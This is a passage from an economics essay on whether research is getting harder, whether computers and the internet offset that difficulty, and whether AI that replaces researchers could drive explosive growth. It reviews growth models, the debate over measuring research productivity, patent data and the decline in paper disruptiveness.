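Suppose that λ is 1, effort grows by 4.3% a year, as it did in the United States, and tools improve by 1% a year. Technology then improves by (1 + 4.3) / 4, or about 1.3% a year. Without better tools, it would improve by about 1.1% a year. So tools that improve by a steady 1% a year raise growth by about a quarter of a percentage point for as long as they keep improving, but they don't make growth accelerate. When growth rises above its steady rate, problems get harder faster, which slows growth again. Tools would have to improve by 6.3% a year instead of 1% to double the steady rate.

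The equation also shows why a steep fall in research productivity is such weak evidence about tools. If growth is steady and effort rises by 4.3% a year, productivity falls by 4.3% a year, whether tools improve by 0%, 1% or 5%. Better tools lead to faster growth, not a slower fall in productivity. Without computers, US research productivity would therefore not have fallen by 6.1% a year for long, because technology would have advanced more slowly and problems would have got harder more slowly too.

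In Mokyr's virtuous circle, T rises with A. In the example, tools improve by about two thirds of a percent for each 1% improvement in technology, which offsets only part of the added difficulty. They would have to improve by 4%, about six times as much, to offset all of it and let a fixed number of researchers keep growth steady. If they improved by more than that, growth would speed up even without more researchers.

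### How long a one-time gain lasts

If a new tool doubles what every researcher achieves and then never improves, it offsets about 13 years of decline, because US research productivity halves every 13 years. During that time, the US economy could keep growing at its old pace without adding researchers. A tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, offsets about 43 years of decline.

The country might prefer to grow faster instead, but the gain would then run out sooner, because problems get harder as technology advances rather than as time passes. With ten times the output, researchers would make about as much progress in the first year as they used to make in eight, and would use up eight of the 43 years. They would make less progress each year after that. If effort stays fixed and no other tool improves, the equation gives the time until growth returns to its old rate as (1 − 1/k) × 18.8 years, where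 k is the size of the gain and 18.8 is 13 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

| One-time gain in researchers' output | Years it lasts at the old pace | Years it lasts if used to go faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 43 | 17 |
| 100-fold | 86 | 19 |

A 100-fold gain speeds up growth for hardly longer than a tenfold one, because researchers reach the harder problems so much sooner, but they do get further. With β at 4, a tenfold gain would leave technology 78% better after 17 years, compared with 17% without the new tool. The country would keep that lead for a long time, but its growth would not stay faster.

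Forecasts about AI often fail to distinguish these two cases. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, science would advance much faster for a couple of decades and then slow down again. For growth to stay faster, AI would have to keep improving research at a higher rate than earlier tools did. Even a very large speed-up in the first few years would not show which of these was happening.

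### Whether anyone can test the view

Nobody has observed recent decades without computers, so the figures for research productivity fit two explanations equally well. Tools may have added nothing while difficulty rose by 5.1% a year, or they may have added 5% a year while difficulty rose by 10.1%. These figures alone could not refute the view, because a supporter could explain any fall by assuming enough extra difficulty. Testing it requires measuring either the tools' effect or the difficulty separately.

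Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how US patent applications between 1968 and 2019 depended on the number of researchers and on research capital, such as laboratories, computers and telescopes. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year, patent applications by 3.2% and the number of researchers by 2.1%. The estimates also showed that capital and researchers are complements, so extra researchers add less and less unless they get more equipment. After allowing for capital, they found no lasting decline in productivity. They conclude that ideas take more sophisticated equipment to find, but are not harder to find as such.

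That is close to saying that difficulty rose and tools offset it, since an idea that takes better equipment to find is a harder idea in the ordinary sense. But we can't tell from the study how much tools helped. It uses patents to measure production, and the result depends on how they are counted. Per unit of research effort, patent applications rose by 0.7% a year, but applications divided by the stock of patents in force, which is closer to how Bloom and colleagues define progress, fell by 1.6% a year. The economists did get broadly similar results with adjusted total factor productivity and with breakthrough patents. A more basic problem is that they built the capital series from what the national accounts call research investment, which includes researchers' salaries, so we can learn little from it about equipment in particular.

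Even with a good measure of tools, institutions could still be to blame for the slowdown, a possibility Narayanan and Kapoor also raise. The essay in Works in Progress suggests that researchers' means of finding ideas have gotten worse without their noticing. Among other causes, it blames grant applications, which take up nearly half of scientists' time by some estimates. If institutions did get worse, part of the apparent rise in difficulty is due to mismanagement, and better management could reverse it. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues instead that ideas naturally get harder to find, so we should expect stagnation by default, even from a culture that is as good at research as ever.

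The most promising test compares researchers who got a tool early with similar ones who got it late. Both groups face the same problems in the same years, under much the same institutions, so rising difficulty and bad management can't explain a gap between them. Economists have studied the spread of the internet among universities in this way. If early users had gained nothing, that would be strong evidence against the view that tools offset a rising difficulty. A gap would support the view, though part of it might come from early users beating others to results that someone would have found anyway.

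### Whether AI would lighten the burden more than search engines did

A search engine can find a paper in seconds, but a researcher still has to read it and may need years of training to understand it. In terms of Jones's model, search engines reduced the time it takes to find knowledge but did little to shorten the time it takes to learn it. They may even have given researchers more to read by turning up more papers that seemed relevant.

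An AI system that reads a whole literature and answers questions about it could reduce how much a researcher has to learn. A biologist with a statistical problem might get a usable answer without studying statistics or finding a statistician to join the team. Early in the spread of chatbots, the newsletter One Useful Thing argued in *And the great gears begin to turn again* that science is slowing down because there is too much to know, and that AI helps with this problem. It cited work in which AI analysed past papers and picked out promising directions for research.

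A researcher who hasn't learned a field may not notice when an AI's answer about it is wrong. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews research on drug companies which found that AI helped most where the company already knew the area deeply and could filter out false leads. If that holds generally, AI will be most useful to people who have already learned the field. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, so prior knowledge would matter less.

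Easier access to distant fields may also not lead people to use them. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they succeed. In the model, AI helps with all combinations and with distant ones most, so at first firms combine more distant ideas. But AI also helps their competitors, so a successful firm loses its lead sooner and a risky project has less time to pay for itself. Under some conditions, firms return to safer combinations of closely related ideas once AI does more than a certain share of the work. This reasoning applies to companies that depend on profits from a temporary monopoly, and much less to university scientists.

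Early evidence on how AI affects science is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that the range of topics studied narrowed by nearly 5%. Hill and Stein, however, found that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

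If AI did lighten the burden, the effect could last longer than that of an ordinary tool, which raises T once by making researchers faster. Part of β, the rate at which research gets harder, presumably comes from the growing amount that each generation has to learn. If AI did that learning for people, new knowledge would no longer add to the burden, and β would fall. If the burden accounts for half of β, which is a guess, β would drop from 4 to 2. Steady growth in the earlier example would then double, from about 1.3% to 2.7% a year, and stay there without any further improvement in AI. The other half of β, which comes from easy ideas running out, would remain even if AI replaced the researchers altogether.

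## The view that AI differs because it can do the researcher's work

A country that wants more researchers has to raise and educate them, which takes about 25 years. Computers made researchers faster at tasks such as calculating and searching, but people still had to choose the questions, design the experiments and make sense of the results. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI will change this. A system that could do everything a researcher does would in effect be another researcher, and a laboratory could get more of them by buying more chips.

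On this view, computers and the internet made human researchers more productive but did not replace them, whereas AI would do the work in their place. This is still a minority view. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) observe in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* that most discussions treat AI as another research tool, like the telescope, the microscope and the computer.

### A better tool or more researchers

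The growth equation introduced earlier has separate terms for the quality of tools, T, and research effort, S:

growth rate of A = T × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S must be the number of researchers, human or artificial, rather than an amount of money. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1, and doubling S has the same effect as doubling T. Adding one AI researcher for every human would then help no more than a tool that doubled every human's productivity, and the gain would last no longer.

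T and S differ in how far they can grow. If calculation takes a fifth of a research team's time, Amdahl's law implies that even an instant computer would let the team do at most 25% more work. An extra researcher helps with every task, so S has no such limit. Computer performance grew by 55% a year for six decades. If T had grown as fast, the equation would imply economic growth above 10% a year, which the United States never came near.

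AI researchers could multiply much faster than human researchers, as fast as someone paid for the chips. If their number doubled every year, and β, the rate at which research gets harder, was 4 as in the earlier example, technology would improve by about 17% a year instead of 1.3%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes AI that can do every research task and applies the equation far outside the range of growth anyone has observed.

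If AI did researchers' work, the change would be easy to see in the statistics. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by its cost. A laboratory that spent the same money on a much larger number of AI researchers would therefore make faster progress with no increase in measured effort, and its measured research productivity would rise steeply.

### The argument for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against world output growing by more than 30% a year. Its main argument for such growth is a feedback loop in which output pays for chips, the chips run AI workers, and the workers produce more output and more ideas. This loop did not work in the past because a richer economy could buy more machines but not more people.

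To see whether the loop speeds up, suppose the economy doubles everything that money can buy. If that includes workers, it can build and staff a second copy of every factory and office, and make twice as much. Research effort doubles too, which improves technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by Bloom and colleagues to put λ/β at 0.32, so twice the effort eventually makes technology 2^0.32 times as good, a gain of 25%. Output then rises by a factor of 2^1.32, or 2.5. The economy can now afford to more than double its inputs, so growth accelerates.

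More generally, growth accelerates if

s + λ/β > 1

where s measures how output responds to the inputs that money can buy. With AI workers s is about 1, and the sum is 1.32. Without them, money buys only machines and buildings, s is about 0.3, and the sum is 0.62. By this reasoning computers could not have made growth accelerate, however good they became, because people still had to work with them. With AI workers, s could fall as low as 0.68 before the acceleration stopped.

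A second argument is that AI could speed up economic growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker as efficient as a human brain would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to save all of its output to grow that fast. Cheaper chips would reduce the saving required.

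Two writers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had made similar arguments before. In 2021 Tom Davidson pointed out that for most of history more people produced more ideas, and those ideas helped feed more people, so growth kept accelerating until birth rates fell. AI could restore that feedback. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a tentative 30% chance if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. They also credit Holden Karnofsky with the argument about a fast-growing digital workforce. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) quotes Karnofsky's 2016 description of a form of transformative AI as "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans", which is a much higher standard than being useful to scientists.

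*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, has since estimated how quickly such a workforce could grow. It estimates that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. After a decade at that rate, companies could run about 10 billion copies for every copy they can run today. Even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall by three quarters each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper calls the result "Cognitive Industrialization" because mental work would become a cheap, standard product.

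They add that better AI may need far more computing power, which would limit the number of copies, and that any tasks AI couldn't do would become bottlenecks. AI may also speed up AI research itself, so that the AI workforce grows partly through its own work.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth. One is that governments might hold AI back, though when England banned exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, smugglers got both out anyway. Another is that land and energy will eventually run short, though the Earth has room for about a hundredfold increase in output before then. A third is that AI might be too unreliable to work unsupervised, so people would have to keep some of the tasks, which would slow down the rest. They judged each of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth,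 and thought it very unlikely that the difficulty of research would prevent it. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

### The people who used to be computers

Machines have replaced people in research before. Until the middle of the 20th century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories and aircraft laboratories employed rooms full of people, many of them women, to do calculations by hand for scientists and engineers. Electronic computers replaced these people rather than making them faster, and the job disappeared. Design software later replaced many draughtsmen, and automatic instruments replaced many laboratory technicians.

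If substitution were enough to speed up research dramatically, it should have done so already. The economist Matt Clancy argued this against Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the 2023 review, in the magazine *Asterisk* (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Machines took over work from human computers, dockworkers and assembly-line workers. A country could in principle have built any number of those machines, and the people they displaced moved to other work, yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year.

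The human computers lost their jobs, but the astronomers and other scientists they worked for kept theirs and gained a better way to do calculations. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over the operators' whole job, with a tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists, which takes over a small part of theirs. In research, one person's whole job is often a small part of someone else's project, so the same machine can replace that person and help the rest of the team.

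Electronic computers took over the arithmetic that human computers had done, but not the work of noticing patterns in the data. Henrietta Leavitt, a human computer at the Harvard College Observatory, noticed that among stars of a certain kind the brighter ones pulsed more slowly, and her discovery gave astronomers a way to measure the distance to other galaxies.

The argument that the precedent of computers and the internet does not apply to AI therefore requires AI to replace everyone whose time limits the pace of a project, not just some of them. If one such person remains, that person's time still limits the pace, and AI is in practice a tool.

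The labour market has followed a similar pattern so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that AI strongly displaces workers from particular tasks but has had only modest effects on total employment. Some workers shifted their effort to other tasks, and firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a fixed list of tasks, because when some tasks disappear, the others can grow or change.

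### How steady automation can go with steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed how machines could take over one research task after another for a century without making growth any faster. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, who proposed the burden of knowledge, and Charles, who worked with Bloom.) Aghion and his coauthors treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines. They argue that growth depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

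In the Asterisk debate, Clancy gave a simplified version. Suppose inventors must complete every task on a long list to keep the economy growing by 2% a year. Machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who did those tasks sit idle, the other half takes as long as before, and invention is no faster. If they retrain and help with the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people, and invention goes twice as fast.

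If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the freed workers add about 1% to the labour available for each task that is left. If research also gets harder, so that each task takes 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. This is a mechanism for the view that tools offset rising difficulty. Tools free people for the work that machines can't do, but this helps only as long as machines keep taking over new tasks.

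Clancy's argument depends heavily on the assumption that machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider machines that take over 1% of the original tasks each year. The two cases look almost the same for the first few decades. After 90 years, however, people would still do 40% of the tasks in Clancy's case but only 10% in theirs, and five years later only 5%. The labour available for each remaining task would double in those five years. Because both cases begin with a long period of steady growth, observing such a period can't show which of them describes the world.

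If the list of research tasks kept getting longer, people would never get near the end of it. The innovation economist Bronwyn Hall made this argument in a comment on Benjamin Jones's work (Hall 2025). Computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones infers from this that new tools may create new tasks for humans. For example, when a detector produces more data than anyone could look at, people have to decide which collisions to record and whether to trust the simulations.

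Besiroglu accepts that people could stay ahead in this way, but sees no reason why each new task should be one that AI can't do. That seems right for an AI that can learn any research task, because it could learn the new ones too. Hall's point is strong against anything narrower, such as the physicists' computers, which could not do the new work they created.

Clancy also asked why, if the idea is sound, past automation never made growth accelerate. Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine automated only a small part of production, that firms had to make expensive changes around it, and that engineers had to invent a new machine for each task. Besiroglu argued that an AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once and fit into existing jobs, and that its makers could extend its abilities largely by adding computing power. Clancy noted that the computing power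 used for AI had already increased enormously over the previous decade without visibly affecting economic growth.

### Where present systems stand

AI systems in 2026 can do more of a researcher's work than a calculator can, but less than a colleague can. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) divide work into steps people do by hand, steps AI does under human oversight, and steps AI does on its own. Much of the research done with AI agents belongs in the second group.

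Andy Hall of Stanford asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extend a published study. In about 45 minutes, it made a plan, collected data from the web, wrote code, ran the regressions, drew the tables and figures, and wrote a memo. It also made some mistakes, as Hall recounts in an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution (*Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research*, 2026). No calculator could do this work, and a research assistant might have needed days. But Hall started from a study that someone else had designed, and he had to find the mistakes.

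If checking such a result takes two hours, one person can check about four a day, whether the agent produces each one in 45 minutes or one minute. Running a thousand agents would not raise that number. In the growth equation, agents like this raise T by a lot, but they don't yet add to S.

Mathematics is further along because a computer can check a proof. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers; a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time; and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them also computer-checkable. When nobody has to check the work by hand, extra copies of the AI are much more like extra mathematicians. However, people had already identified the famous problems as worth solving.

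Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect human judgement to remain necessary for perhaps another decade. By judgement they mean skills such as seeing which facts matter in context, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. In their equation, new ideas depend on existing knowledge, the number of scientists and how productive each scientist is, and AI raises only productivity. But they assume, without deriving it from evidence, that judgement will stay hard for AI. They cite a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble with far more ordinary work, dropping promising directions and never changing course.

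### How many tasks machines would have to take over

No single share of tasks marks the point where the precedent stops applying. It depends partly on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory with unlimited simulations may need fewer experiments, for instance, but probably not zero. Economists describe this with a number, θ, which is lower when bottlenecks are stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the gain in output when people do a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the others in unlimited amounts:

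gain = f^((1 − θ)/θ)

They apply it to the whole economy, but the arithmetic is the same for research. The table assumes that people move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | Gain if no task can make up for another | Gain with strong bottlenecks (θ = −2) | Gain with milder bottlenecks (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
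| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |

To make research ten times faster, machines would have to do 90% of the tasks if no task can make up for another, and about 68% if θ is −1. Jones also assumes that θ is −1 but accounts for the tasks machines already do, and finds that AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' current work, however capable it was.

These are one-off gains, so the time they take matters as much as their size. Suppose machines took over three quarters of research tasks and made researchers 16 times as productive. If that took a century, researchers' productivity would rise by 2.8% a year. With β at 4 and effort growing by 4.3% a year, the growth equation then gives growth of about 1.8%, which would hardly stand out from the past. If it took 20 years, their productivity would rise by 14% a year, which would push growth towards 4.5% until the gain ran out.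 For growth to stay fast after that, machines would have to do all the tasks, including any new ones.

Clancy and Besiroglu largely agree. Both think that explosive growth, which they define as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, requires automation that either accelerates or becomes complete. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance if AI can do nearly everything people do, and Clancy gave it 10–20%. Besiroglu argued that a sceptic would have to show that AI can never do a large share of tasks, about a quarter or more, or that automation will take around a century.

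Clancy expects it to be slow because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops and diseases take time to develop, many professions require a licence, some jobs can only be learned by doing them, and a lot of intelligence goes into contests, such as lawsuits and advertising, where one side gains at the other's expense. Besiroglu thinks that abundant AI labour would get around many of these, for example by testing dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy finds such answers speculative, and doesn't trust economic models to predict a world so unlike the one they were built to describe.

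They also disagree about when AI will be able to do the work. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, automation accelerates growth, but so gradually that output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40, as Agrawal and colleagues report in *AI in Science*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects AI that can do human work in general around the end of this decade, and interprets Jones's figures as implying that it will arrive in the 2040s or later. The blog attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to that difference in dates. Clancy would reject that explanation, because most of the little bottlenecks would remain when such an AI arrived.

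## Whether research productivity has really fallen

The arguments so far depend on US research productivity having fallen steeply while computers and the internet spread, which some economists deny. If they are right, these tools may not have failed, and their record gives no reason to expect AI to fail. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, count at least five ways to measure research productivity and find that they don't rise and fall together, so whether productivity fell depends a good deal on the measure.

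### Total factor productivity as a measure of ideas

Guzey and Rischel (2021) argued in an online critique of Bloom and colleagues that nobody should ever use total factor productivity to measure innovation, partly because it reflects much besides ideas. Clancy, in a review for the OECD, cites work by Vollrath that traces part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less. Estimates of total factor productivity also depend on the model used. *Is Chinese total factor productivity lower today than it was in 1956?* points out that one estimate puts China's total factor productivity higher in 1956, when the country was very poor, than today.

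Total factor productivity can also miss real advances. A new treatment for back pain that lets people return to work raises both output and hours worked, so measured productivity may not change.

These are good reasons to distrust small movements in the figure, but Bloom and colleagues found a very large decline. Effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity would have held steady only if growth had also risen 23-fold, for example from 2% a year to 46%. If true growth in the 2000s had been twice what statisticians recorded, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold.

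Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the research effort of the same period, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. The delay alone doesn't explain the decline. If research takes 20 years to pay off, each year's growth should be divided by the effort of 20 years earlier, which was smaller by a factor of 2.3 because effort grew by 4.3% a year. This makes research look 2.3 times as productive in every year but doesn't change the rate of decline.

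The loss of value of earlier discoveries matters more. Pests adapt to pesticides, for instance, so some farm research only keeps yields from falling. If this upkeep takes a growing share of research, researchers may be finding as many ideas as before while yields rise more slowly. Raising yields would still take more research than it used to.

### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Guzey and Rischel also argue that technology advances mostly through new categories of things. People stopped breeding faster horses and built cars, so someone who tracked only horses would have concluded that transport research was failing.

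Works in Progress compares this to music. Progressive rock is less innovative than it was in the 1970s, but innovation has continued in newer genres such as hyperpop. Chips may be similar, since computers can improve through parallel processing or more efficient software even if transistors stop shrinking.

Bloom and colleagues anticipated the objection that researchers keep productivity up by moving to new fields, which is one reason they looked at outcomes that cover many technologies. Years of life saved can come from antibiotics, chemotherapy or gene therapy, and a company's sales can come from any product it invents. If the objection were right, research productivity should have held steady on these broad measures, but it fell on most of them.

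But the reply is only as reliable as the broad measures it uses. Guzey and Rischel reject total factor productivity as a measure, the firm data are crude, and the medical cases rely on counts of publications or trials. So new fields probably make up for some of the decline in old ones. They are unlikely to make up for all of it, because then broad measures as different as life expectancy and company sales would have to be wrong in the same direction.

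### Equal percentages or equal additions

Whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute amounts matters more. Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas. In Clancy's example, US agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to around 150. Annual growth therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, so research productivity fell by a third when measured by percentage growth but didn't fall when measured in bushels.

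For chips, research productivity rises instead of falling if output is measured by transistors added rather than by doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the study points out that 25 doublings had made chips 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling might take 25 times as many researchers as the first, but it would add 32 million times as many transistors, or about 1.3 million times as many per researcher.

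Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that whole economies also grow by roughly the same amount each year. If US total factor productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 each year since. That increase was 2.45% of productivity in 1947, but only 1.2% by 1987, when productivity had roughly doubled. Philippon concludes that the slowdown in US productivity is an illusion, because economists had no reason to expect growth at a constant percentage.

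The table compares the two ways of counting. For the US economy, it combines Philippon's additions with the 4.3% yearly growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues report.

| Case | Rise in technology | Rise in effort | Research productivity, counting percentages | Research productivity, counting additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1947–1987 | 2-fold | 5.4-fold | down 11-fold | down 5.4-fold |
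| Corn yield, 1980–2008 | 1.5-fold | none | down 1.5-fold | no change |
| Chip density, 25 doublings | 32 million-fold | 25-fold | down 25-fold | up 1.3 million-fold |

The two results always differ by the factor by which technology improved. For chips, that factor is so large that it outweighs everything else. The economy's technology only doubled, so counting additions halves the factor by which research productivity fell, and research still ends up less than a fifth as productive as it was.

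Philippon's finding therefore removes the slowdown in growth but not the fall in research productivity. A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), acknowledges that equal additions do not solve the research productivity puzzle. In the growth equation used earlier, equal additions from a constant number of researchers would mean that β, the rate at which research gets harder, is 1. But the number of researchers wasn't constant. If effort grows by 4.3% a year, technology grows by about 1.5%, and tools stay the same, additions stay equal only if β is 1 + 4.3/1.5, or about 3.9, which is close to the value of 4 in the earlier examples.

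Still, the evidence that growth is additive is strong. Jones and colleagues repeatedly used an additive model and an exponential model to forecast US productivity ten years ahead, with data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% chance of being the better one, but by the end the additive model's probability was close to 100%. Its mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. The additive model also did better in almost all of the 23 countries they examined.

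The economist David Weil was not entirely convinced, saying in *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth* that an invention that makes everyone 5% more productive also gives next year's inventor a better laboratory, so gains should build on each other. Mokyr describes the same virtuous circle. Philippon answers that one good tool isn't enough. A microscope may lead to new molecules and then to better health, but the gains stop building on each other unless the molecules help someone build a better microscope.

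Philippon also asks what would have happened if the US productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Total factor productivity today would be 58% higher if growth is exponential and 10% higher if it is additive. Philippon finds the 58% figure implausible.

### More patents per dollar, less growth

Research productivity can fall because researchers find fewer ideas or because each idea does less for growth:

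growth / effort = (ideas / effort) × (growth / ideas)

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) meas  the two parts separately, using patents as a stand-in for ideas. It links US patents to confidential Census Bureau records on private employers of every size from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose about 1.5-fold over four decades. Citations per dollar rose too. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged, then fell back, but ended higher than they began.

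Patents per dollar fell among firms listed on the stock market, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied. But listed firms account for a shrinking share of patents, as does manufacturing, whose share fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Studying only listed firms can therefore make a shift towards other kinds of firm look like a loss of productivity.

Patents also remained linked to growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points in 2012–2017. The decline was in the growth that a firm's own patents and other measured traits do not explain. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies keep rivals from using them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* likewise suggests that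 the problem may be selling ideas rather than finding them.

But patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation* (2025) objects that economists count every patent as one innovation, whether it covers a small improvement or a technology that changes the whole economy. Fort and colleagues partly meet this objection by counting citations and breakthroughs. They acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth, and may have become harder to find.

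Part of the dispute over patents is again whether to count additions to knowledge, as Fort and colleagues do, or percentage growth. If an idea has to enlarge the stock of knowledge by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume, then more patents per dollar is not enough to show that productivity held steady. Research spending roughly tripled over the period, so the growth rate of the patent stock would have had to triple too. Fort and colleagues report that the national growth rate rose, with large swings along the way.

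In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimate how research affects manufacturers' output, without using patents. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why managers have not noticed and cut their research budgets if research productivity is falling by 8–10% a year at the typical firm.

One possible answer is that firms increasingly take business from each other. Suppose a company's new product earns it $3 billion, of which $2 billion comes from sales that a rival loses. The economy gains only the other $1 billion. Ando and colleagues find that competition through research has grown sharply since 1990, and infer that new products become obsolete sooner. So research could be earning firms more while each dollar spent on it adds less to national growth.

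If Fort and colleagues are right, companies got more patents from each dollar of research spending in the decades when they acquired computers and the internet, but the extra patents did not bring a matching gain in economic growth. In that case, an AI that produced more inventions would not solve the problem by itself.

### Disruptive papers

None of these measures is strong evidence about science itself. The number of papers has grown mostly because the number of authors has. Clancy reports that papers per author stayed stable through the 20th century and have risen slightly since. It is harder to measure whether each paper still contributes as much. The most famous attempt is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, by Park, Leahey and Funk (2023).

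They reasoned that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite it and stop citing what came before. When a paper merely builds on earlier work, later authors cite both. To score a paper, they look at everything published in the next five years that cites the paper or any of its references:

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 40, b is 10 and c is 50, the score is (40 − 10)/(40 + 10 + 50), or 0.3. Scores run from −1, for a paper that only reinforces earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

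Park and colleagues computed the score for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In the physical sciences, the average score for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. The average also fell in every other broad field they examined, and among patents.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) found that papers with no references recorded in the database accounted for the reported decline. If a paper's references are missing, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so b and c are both zero and the paper automatically gets the top score of 1. Older papers are more likely to lack recorded references. If 30% of papers from 1950 lacked them, only 3% of papers from 2010 did, and every other paper scored zero, the average would drop from 0.3 to 0.03 even though science had not changed.

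Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They left out papers without references, used their critics' preferred data and measure, and still found a significant decline. They also pointed out that the critics' own statistical model showed a decline, and that the critics' data set contained nearly three times as many papers without references as the original study's. Disruptiveness does seem to have declined, but the dramatic averages in the original study don't reliably show by how much.

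Better tools may have lowered the scores. Search engines make it easier to find the earlier work a paper builds on and cite it alongside the paper, which moves later works from a to b. Longer reference lists have a similar effect because they give later authors more chances to cite one of the references. Park and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for changes in citation habits, but the adjustments may not have caught everything.

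Even if taken at face value, the finding is about the average paper. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant for decades. By this measure, science kept producing major breaks with the past at about the same rate while the number of researchers and papers grew greatly.

### Nobel prizes and other signs

In *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to compare the best discoveries of each decade. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers judged 1,370 pairs and rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest. Across the sciences, Clancy finds no clear sign in the results that scientists prefer discoveries from more recent decades to those of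 the 1940s.

The number of scientists grew many times over in that period. If the best work got no better, each scientist contributed less by this standard. Two obvious objections are that older discoveries have had more time to prove their importance, and that the survey leaves out computer science, one of the most productive new fields, because it has no Nobel prize.

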